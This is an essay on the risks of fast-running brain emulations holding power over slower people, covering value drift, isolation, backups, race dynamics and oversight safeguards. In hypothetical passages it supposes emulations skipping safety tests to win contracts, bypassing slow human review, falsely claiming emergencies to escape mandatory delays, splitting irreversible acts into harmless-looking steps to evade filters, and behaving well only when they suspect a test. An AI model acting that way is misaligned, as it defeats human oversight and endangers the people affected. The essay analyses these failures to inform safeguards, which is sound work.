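Value drift is gradual, unchosen change in what a mind cares about. It matters most when people have given an emulation power because of what the original person was like.

Suppose a city asks an emulation of a strict engineer to approve dam designs. Each subjective year, it accepts a safety margin 1 per cent smaller than the year before, because nothing has gone wrong. After a subjective century, it accepts 37 per cent of the original margin. A human engineer who relaxed at this rate would take a hundred calendar years to reach the same point, and floods would probably test some of the weaker dams in that time. At k = 1,000, the emulation's century takes five weeks, and the builders may not have poured any concrete yet. The emulation might never notice the change, since it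 would judge each year's decisions by the standards it held that year.

Some changes in a person's values are improvements. Most people would be glad, for example, if someone grew more concerned about strangers over a lifetime. But whoever appointed the engineer would still want to know about any such change before relying on the engineer's judgement.

Sandberg calls a related limit a "change budget". A person, a program or an organisation can change to some extent and remain the same in the ways that matter, but too much change of the wrong kind destroys what made it valuable. On his account, the budget depends on the amount of change rather than the length of time, and faster information processing uses it up sooner.

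Sandberg adds that a change which would destroy a thing's identity if it happened instantly may be acceptable if it happens gradually. A fast emulation could go through a thousand subjective years of small adjustments in one calendar year. The change would seem gradual to the emulation, but to a colleague who had been away that year, it might seem so sudden that a different person appeared to be doing the job.

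Human data give a rough idea of how long a person's character remains a good guide. Atherton and colleagues found that people mostly kept their rank on each trait over time, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.80. Suppose the correlation for conscientiousness is 0.8 after 12 years and falls by the same proportion every 12 years. After 120 subjective years, or 44 calendar days at k = 1,000, the correlation would be 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11. If an employer chose someone more conscientious than 98 per cent of people, the emulation would by then be more conscientious than only about 58 per cent of them, on average, so the employer would have gained very little by choosing carefully.

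This is probably too pessimistic. Questionnaires are imprecise, so some of the gap between 0.8 and 1 is measurement error, which does not build up over time. Part of a person's character may also depend on wiring that experience barely affects. If the correlation levelled off at 0.5, the emulation would on average remain more conscientious than 84 per cent of people. We cannot tell from twelve years of data whether the correlation would level off or keep falling over centuries.

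Neither calculation allows for an emulation moving outside the human range. A stable personality also would not guarantee stable values, because a conscientious person can work just as diligently for a bad cause as for a good one.

### Would the brain run out of room?

An emulation might change simply because new memories displaced old ones. How soon this would happen depends on how much a brain can store and how much it keeps, and we have only rough estimates of both.

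Hanson assumed in 1994 that a working brain model would need 10¹⁵ bits of memory. Scaling the Zanichelli team's more recent mouse estimate by neuron count gives about 10¹⁶ bits for a human. The table uses the smaller figure and assumes 16 waking hours a day.

| Information kept per waking second | Subjective time to fill 10¹⁵ bits | Calendar time at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 48 million years | 48,000 years |
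| 1,000 bits | 48,000 years | 48 years |
| 1,000,000 bits | 48 years | 17 days |

The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in the 1980s that people retain only one or two bits per second. At that rate, an emulated person would take tens of millions of subjective years to fill the 10¹⁵ bits. But most of those bits may describe the brain's machinery, leaving little room for new memories. If only a millionth of them could store what a person learns, one bit per second would fill that space in 48 years. These estimates therefore range from less than a human lifetime to longer than our species has existed.

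New learning is more likely to blur or overwrite a brain's older memories than to fill the brain up suddenly, as files fill a disk. If an engineer became strict after seeing a bridge collapse in her twenties, her emulation might become less cautious as it slowly lost that memory. It could learn what had happened from a recording, but that might not influence it as much as remembering the collapse.

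### Solitude at high speed

A fast emulation may also spend a very long time alone. Hanson thought an emulation with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide, but even crude fingers and eyes or ears might make its life worth living. Some evidence comes from people in isolation, but it concerns mood and concentration more than the quality of decisions.

Psychiatrists who have interviewed prisoners in long solitary confinement describe hallucinations, paranoia, trouble concentrating and loss of impulse control. An emulation with these symptoms would have poor judgement. But prisons do not choose people for solitary confinement at random, and some of the prisoners were already ill or impulsive. Researchers who followed prisoners in Colorado for a year found little of the decline they had expected, though critics dispute their methods.

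Polar and space crews are more like an emulation that has volunteered for demanding work. They pass screening, and they have company and a purpose. Even so, people who winter at Antarctic stations often report bad sleep, irritability and lapses of concentration. In 2010 and 2011, six men spent 520 days sealed inside a mock spacecraft in Moscow. They completed the mission. Two seemed hardly affected, but others slept badly or had conflicts, and one reported low mood for most of the mission. At k = 1,000, an emulation would live through 520 subjective days in twelve and a half hours.

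In an online debate about a human-like mind running at a million times human speed (k = 1,000,000), one side argued that such a life would be unbearable. A person would seem to take weeks to finish a sentence. The mind could hold a million conversations at once to have enough to read, but each reply would still seem to take weeks or months. Six minutes without human contact would feel like more than a decade alone, which few hermits have endured. On this view, anyone who could bear it would no longer think much like a human.

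The other side thought that a person of the right temperament could cope with the isolation. Good writers already shut out the world for a time, and some people would happily devote decades to solitary study. The mind could download books and write its own. It could slow down for conversation and speed up again while it waited for an answer. Its makers could also run two or three such minds, so that each had company at full speed.

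The two sides were partly describing different situations. Much of the first argument is about a mind that stays at full speed, and much of the second is about one that can leave that state whenever it likes. Isolation that a person can end is different from imprisonment, but even someone who chose it might not notice her own judgement getting worse. Nobody has tested whether a human being can stay sane for centuries under either arrangement.

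The sceptics also suggested that a mind which could edit itself would have to alter its personality drastically to cope with centuries alone. These edits might cure its loneliness, but they would use up Sandberg's change budget. The city that hired the strict engineer might end up with someone who no longer cared much about dams.

### Company and slow rest

The obvious remedy for loneliness is companions who run at the same speed. Hanson imagined communities of emulations in bodies about seven millimetres tall, living among tiny trees and houses at 260 times the speed of people. An artificial sun would rise and set 260 times a day so that their days felt normal.

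Companions would also have to be close together. Hanson estimates that emulations at k = 1,000 need to be within 15 kilometres of each other for a virtual meeting to feel natural. At k = 1,000,000, they would need to be within 15 metres.

Having companions would do less to prevent value drift, because a group can drift together. If every engineer in an emulated office accepts a safety margin 1 per cent smaller each year, none of them will seem careless to the others. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Branwen argues that academics who shut themselves away for a millennium would almost certainly waste their talents. At k = 1,000, an emulated group could spend a millennium in isolation in one calendar year.

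Running at ordinary speed most of the time would reduce both problems. An emulation that ran at k = 1,000 for one hour a day and at ordinary speed for the other 23 would live through about 43 subjective years in a calendar year, roughly one working life, instead of a thousand. It would also spend most of each calendar day at the same pace as its human friends and colleagues, who could tell it if it seemed to be changing.

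An emulation could run much slower than that in retirement. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains how Hanson estimated the lowest speed worth choosing. Halving an emulation's speed roughly halves the cost of computing, but storing its brain costs the same at any speed. Once storage is the main expense, slowing down further saves little. Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest emulations was one ten-billionth of human speed, at which a thousand calendar years would feel like about three seconds.

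Such a retiree would hardly change, so its employer could wake it later and ask it what the project was originally for. But slowing down would not undo any drift that had already happened.

### Starting again from a saved copy

Employers could instead limit how old any working copy gets. Hanson suggested in 1994 that if minds failed after some critical age, employers might train emulations only up to that age, save the result, and return to the saved state whenever they needed a fresh worker.

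Suppose an employer trains an engineer's emulation for ten subjective years, saves it at a subjective age of 50, and then runs copies that each work for 20 subjective years. At k = 1,000, the training takes less than four calendar days and each copy lasts about a week. The employer would need about 50 copies, one after another, to cover a calendar year. No copy would get older than 70, and each would start with the same values.

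In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most work to go to much shorter-lived copies, which he calls spurs. An emulation makes a spur at the start of a working day, and the spur ends or retires when the day is over. An eight-hour subjective day lasts 29 calendar seconds at k = 1,000. Hanson estimates that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but they would lose the chance to learn from their work.

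How much this forgetting matters depends on the kind of knowledge. A copy restarted after a calendar year would have year-old knowledge of the outside world, where dams and rivers would have changed little. But it would have missed a thousand subjective years of work by other fast minds. It would also repeat any mistake its predecessor had learned to avoid, because the saved state contains the original's blind spots as well as its good character.

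Written notes could pass on some of what each copy learned, but they could also bring back the drift. If each copy recorded the smallest safety margin it had accepted, and the next treated that margin as normal, the margin could shrink as steadily as before, even though each copy started with the engineer's original values. Stored strategies weakened the refusals of Shao and colleagues' coding agent in a similar way. The risk would be lower if the notes recorded how a dam had performed but not what the last copy thought acceptable.

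The employer could also use saved copies to check for drift directly, by giving the saved engineer and the oldest working copy the same hundred designs and comparing which ones they approved. This would be better than a single round of the balloon game. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covers 358 measures of attitudes to risk, found that people's scores on behavioural tests were much less stable over time than their descriptions of themselves. A change in score from one round to another could therefore be noise, so operators who used the game would need to repeat it many times.

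If the two engineers disagreed, someone would still have to decide whether the older one had drifted or had learned something. The saved engineer could ask for the older one's reasons, but she might need many subjective years to understand them, and by then she would have started to change too.

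## What would make a sped-up emulation careful or careless with slower people?

An emulation can become careless even if its values never change. A driver who gets full insurance may take corners faster, though she cares about pedestrians as much as before. Running on a fast computer would change an emulation's circumstances in similar ways, starting with how much it would lose in an accident.

### Accidents and backups

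Hanson expects emulations to save an archive copy every five subjective minutes, which is 0.3 calendar seconds at k = 1,000. If they do, an emulation destroyed in a crash while driving a truck would lose at most five subjective minutes, while a pedestrian killed in the same crash would have no copy to be restored from.

Human drivers protect pedestrians partly by protecting themselves. Suppose a shortcut along an icy road carries a small risk of a crash that would kill the driver and one pedestrian. If the driver values her own life ten times as much as a stranger's, concern for herself makes up ten-elevenths of her reason to take the longer road. An emulation with a fresh backup could be restored after the crash, so it would have only the remaining eleventh, which is concern for the pedestrian.

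In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a conscious robot called Shriya who dies in a parachuting accident and returns a week later from a five-month-old backup. He compares her death to that of a video-game character who goes back to the last save point, and suggests that this may be why she was so willing to jump.

A newly copied person would still have the habits of someone with one life, such as slowing down on ice and staying back from ledges. Misleading experience might weaken these habits. Suppose an emulation tries a stunt 100 times and one attempt in twenty destroys its body. It restarts about five times, but each restored copy dates from before the crash, so the emulation remembers about 95 successes and no failures. People in the button-pressing experiments took more gambles when they had not seen the rare loss. An emulation could read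 the accident log, but it would have no memory of being hurt to make the log vivid.

Backups protect less well against large disasters. Hanson's 1994 figure for a brain model is 10¹⁵ bits. Sending that much over a one-gigabit connection would take 11.6 calendar days, or 32 subjective years at k = 1,000. Sending only the changes since the last copy would be much quicker, but an emulation whose data centre burned down might still lose much more than five minutes.

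Keeping copies in several places helps an emulation survive if the same event is unlikely to destroy them all. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, show that an individual can have a chance of surviving for ever if the number of copies grows with the logarithm of time. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of destruction each year, and the survivors replace any that are lost. With three copies, the chance of losing all three in a year is one in a million. If the emulation adds a copy each time its age grows tenfold, the chance of total loss in year t is at most 1/t², which shrinks fast enough to leave a real chance that total loss never happens.

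Hanson expects emulations to fear war even though they need not fear death, because a war could destroy every copy at once. They would share people's interest in preventing wars, but have much less selfish reason to prevent a local accident.

Willingness to risk one's own safety can also help other people. Schwitzgebel asks whether firefighters should save two ordinary humans or two robots whose backups are seven months old, and thinks they should probably save the humans. An emulation that agreed might enter the fire itself to rescue the humans.

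Legal liability could restore some of the lost motive for caution. Schwitzgebel's restored Shriya might argue that she should not go to prison for a crime she cannot remember. A reader replied that people like her could then commit crimes and escape punishment by restoring themselves. Hanson expects all copies of one person, which he calls a clan, to share liability. A clan that had to pay heavily for every pedestrian its members hit would have a reason to make them take the longer road. Investigators could also question the copy saved just before a crash about what the driver knew.

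### The cost of talking to people

A calendar hour of human review takes 42 subjective days for an emulation that stays at k = 1,000. Someone speaking to it at 150 words a minute would deliver one word every seven subjective minutes.

Sandberg notes that the slowest participant sets the pace of any interaction, which gives fast systems an incentive to talk mostly to each other. Organisations already sideline people who respond slowly, and engineers design software to make as few requests as possible to its slow components.

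Suppose an emulation's fast colleague can review a plan in one subjective hour, with a 15 per cent chance of catching a serious mistake. A human would take one calendar hour, or 1,000 subjective hours for the emulation, and have a 20 per cent chance. Choosing the human means waiting another 999 subjective hours for five extra percentage points. If the emulation counts only its own time, it should choose the human only if the mistake would waste more than about 20,000 hours of its work. It could choose the colleague without any hostility to people, but the missed mistakes might harm only people.

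A sped-up emulation could slow down to human speed for a conversation, so that an hour of talking would feel like an hour. But if it did this once a week and ran at 1,000 times human speed the rest of the time, about 19 subjective years would pass between conversations. Most of what it knew about people's worries would come from written reports or from other fast minds.

This problem might be mild at first. Hanson argued in 1994 that the first emulations would work mainly with ordinary people and machinery built for human speeds, so running much faster might not be worth the cost. As emulations became a larger part of the economy, whole communities could profitably adopt a faster standard speed, and humans would then start to seem slow by comparison.

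### Speed classes and races

Hanson expects emulations to cluster at certain speeds, each about eight times faster than the one below. If the slowest class ran at human speed, the next three would run at 8, 64 and 512 times that speed. A meeting that lasts an hour for someone one class down would last eight hours for the emulation, and one that lasts an hour for someone three classes down would last about three weeks. Hanson thinks this would lead to a class system in which faster minds have higher status.

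Hanson also expects managers to run fast, because speed lets them coordinate more tasks and supervise more workers. The emulations whose decisions affected the most people would therefore tend to be those for whom listening to people would take the most subjective time. Politics might not correct this. Hanson considers giving each emulation votes in proportion to its speed, which would give a thousand humans together only as many votes as one emulation at k = 1,000.

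Speed classes could also help people keep control if each class dealt regularly with the next. Sandberg notes that human societies already have layers that change at different rates, such as slow constitutions beneath faster laws and policies. Control fails when the layers lose contact with each other. He thinks this may have contributed to the financial crisis, because regulators did not understand the new financial products.

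Competition gives fast minds another reason to take less care. Sandberg cites a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI and safety work slows them down. The teams tend to end up neglecting safety, and none of them would gain by changing course alone. The race is more dangerous if the teams can see each other's progress.

For example, two firms compete for a contract worth 100, and each can test its product for a week or skip the test. An untested product has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident that costs the winner 200. If both firms test, each has an even chance of winning and expects 50. If only one skips the test, it is sure to win and expects 80, while the other gets nothing. If both skip it, each expects 40. Each firm therefore does better by skipping the test, whatever its rival does, but both end up worse off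 than if they had both tested, as does anyone injured in an accident.

High speed makes this conflict worse because it shortens the design work but not the test. If a human firm spends nine weeks on design and skips a one-week test, it saves only a tenth of the time, and a better-organised rival that runs the test might still finish first. At k = 1,000, the design takes about an hour and a half, so skipping the test saves nearly all of the time and whoever skips it finishes first.

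### Would human motives be enough?

Some writers think emulations would be safe, at least compared with other powerful AI systems, because they would start with human minds. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) summarises the case Bostrom made in *Superintelligence*. People have long experience of understanding human minds, and emulations could understand people in return. Emulations should also inherit human motives and values. Because scanning a brain needs enormous investment, society should have time to prepare.

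Mineault and colleagues find weaknesses in all of this. People may be unable to follow the reasoning of a much faster mind. Even with a perfect record of its thoughts, a person would need 2.7 years to replay one calendar day of an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed. An emulation may also inherit aggression and a desire for power. Crude early emulations might speed up work on their successors, leaving less time to prepare.

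They add that emulation would be an improvement as long as it was safer than other routes to human-level AI. That is a fair reply, but it does not justify running an emulation fast. At human speed (k = 1), an emulation would still have its human motives, and people could follow its reasoning about as well as they follow each other's.

Those motives developed in a world where people have roughly equal powers and can respond to each other in time. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports Eth's view that emulation is probably the best path to safe AI, especially if engineers copy particularly moral people. It also gives the counterargument that a copy may behave less morally than the original because its abilities and surroundings are so different. Someone who never bullied her colleagues may have held back out of kindness or because she knew they could retaliate.

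More recent writers also disagree. The forum post *Alignment as uploading with more steps* expresses confidence that an emulation would protect its original's interests. It concedes that running the copy 10,000 times faster than everything else until it went insane could break this bond, but holds that any competent plan would avoid this. However, a sane emulation could still skip a test to beat a rival, and one that is loyal to its original might not care about the people next to its factory.

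Another post, *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, accepts that a true emulation would be mostly aligned with human interests, though it would be very powerful and disconnected from humanity. It mainly warns that researchers would first learn to copy parts of the brain's workings, and that AI developers could use those parts to build dangerous systems. A commenter replied that mapping the brain's wiring carried only a small risk of this and would probably teach researchers important things about making AI safe.

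The post also warns against using machine learning to fill gaps in a brain model. The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge as its artificial learning rules took over. If the divergence became serious after a subjective year, an emulation at k = 1,000 would reach that point in under nine hours. But testers could also use that speed to run the model through ten subjective years in less than four days before giving it any power.

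### Whom to copy

In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) propose rules for choosing the first person to upload. Candidates should be volunteers aged 21 to 65 who give informed consent. They should dislike conflict, care about others' welfare and have little desire for power. Project staff and their families could not volunteer, because they might feel pressured to and their colleagues could not judge them objectively. A training period, borrowed from astronaut selection, would let the researchers get to know the candidates and give candidates time to withdraw.

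These rules address the inherited desire for power, but they might not produce a careful emulation. Feygin and colleagues also want someone who has been happy for a long time, so they favour people who value achievement, independence and "stimulation" (excitement and novelty). They give little weight to "security" (safety and stability) or to "conformity", which includes restraining impulses that might harm others. Anyone choosing an emulation to run a chemical plant would probably want one that values security and conformity more.

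Copying an exemplary person might not ensure that the emulation treats slower people carefully. Mineault and colleagues note that even a copy of someone like Gandhi could turn out differently if it had different experiences, as identical twins do. Later employers would also choose for themselves which emulations to use. Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans, whose members would be as exceptional as today's billionaires and heads of state. He expects many of them to be conscientious and agreeable, since those traits help at work, but the market would reward concern for slower people only where it was profitable.

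### Waiting periods and slowing down

Authorities could require a calendar delay before any irreversible act, such as releasing a chemical or publishing a dangerous secret. A week's delay would let news arrive and give people a chance to object. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would spend about 19 subjective years waiting, unless it paused or worked on something else.

The rule needs a way to recognise irreversible acts. Sandberg describes a similar difficulty with the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock markets. A trigger that is too broad causes false alarms, and one that is too narrow misses real trouble while giving people a false sense of security.

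Even a good filter for irreversible acts would give human reviewers a lot of work. Suppose an emulation makes 100 decisions per subjective day. At a speed-up of k = 1,000, that is 100,000 per calendar day. Suppose ten of those 100,000 are irreversible. A filter that catches 99 per cent of irreversible acts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would send reviewers about 1,010 cases a day, of which only about ten would be irreversible. It would still miss an average of one irreversible act every ten days. A fast mind could also divide a large step into many small ones that each looked harmless.

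The emulation would need an exemption from the week's delay for emergencies, such as a tank about to burst. It would then be tempted to treat many situations as emergencies. Requiring it to justify each one afterwards, and fining its clan for false claims, would discourage this without slowing a genuine rescue.

Another rule could require emulations to slow to human speed for decisions that affect people. This should be practical, since Hanson expects emulations to be able to change speed by changing hardware. A slowed emulation would find a public meeting bearable and could answer questions at a normal pace. But its fast colleagues would live through 83 days during a two-hour meeting, and its work would be out of date when it returned. It might also have spent months of subjective time settling its opinion before the meeting began. The rule would do more good if the emulation had to hear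 from people before it started planning.

### Review by another emulation

Review by another emulation takes much less calendar time than review by a human. At k = 1,000, a reviewer could study a plan for a subjective week in ten minutes. A freshly restored copy of the planner would not have spent years defending the plan. A copy running at human speed would barely notice a day's delay, so it would have less reason to recommend skipping a slow test.

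However, such copies share the planner's blind spots. Suppose one plan in ten contains a serious mistake, and an independent reviewer misses one mistake in ten. Review then cuts the rate of bad plans from 10 to 1 per cent. If half the mistakes come from a blind spot that the reviewer shares, the rate falls only to 5.5 per cent. The reviewer may also want its clan to prosper, and Hanson thinks favouritism within clans would be a worse problem than favouritism within families is today. A better reviewer would be an emulation of somebody else, preferably someone with experience of the people the plan affects.

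Firms might refuse outside review to protect their secrets. Hanson suggests sealing temporary copies of two emulations in a "safe", where one can show the other its private information. Only a single bit comes out, such as a yes or no to the plan. This would protect the secret, but an outsider wouldn't learn the reasons for the answer.

Hanson also expects emulations to agree to occasional tests in simulations that they cannot tell from reality. An emulation that suspected a test would have a reason to behave well even when no human could keep up with it. The simulated humans would need to run at only a thousandth of its speed, so simulating them would take less computing power. But a careful emulation might mistake a real disaster for a test and respond too casually.

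### Limits on speed

A cap on k would shorten the subjective wait when an emulation consults people directly. At k = 8, an hour of human review would take one subjective working day, which an employee might reasonably accept. The cap would also reduce the competitive pressure to skip tests, because each test would take up a smaller share of a project. It would not greatly reduce total work, since 125 copies at k = 8 do as much thinking as one emulation at k = 1,000.

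A speed limit would lengthen tasks that copies cannot divide among themselves. It would also rule out some uses of speed that protect people, such as controlling an airbag or correcting a valve before the pressure rises, so those might need exemptions. Enforcing the limit would be even harder. Someone who secretly ran at k = 1,000 while everyone else obeyed would have an enormous advantage, so inspectors would need access to private computers everywhere.

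Sandberg thinks governments probably cannot control the growth of computing in general, but can impose speed limits in particular settings, such as the delays proposed for stock markets to restrain high-speed trading. A city could apply the same idea to contracts by accepting bids only at the end of each month and requiring proof of testing. Emulations could still think as fast as they liked, but they would gain nothing by finishing first, and skipping a week-long test would no longer help them win.

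All these safeguards also burden the emulation. Saad (2025) argues that if AI systems deserve moral concern, it would be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting them threaten humanity. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) includes a case called "Emma the Emulation", which involves training emulations and running extensive safety tests on them in a high-security laboratory. If Emma ran at k = 1,000, a month of such tests would be 83 years of confinement for her. The testers could spare her most of this by pausing her whenever they needed time to think.
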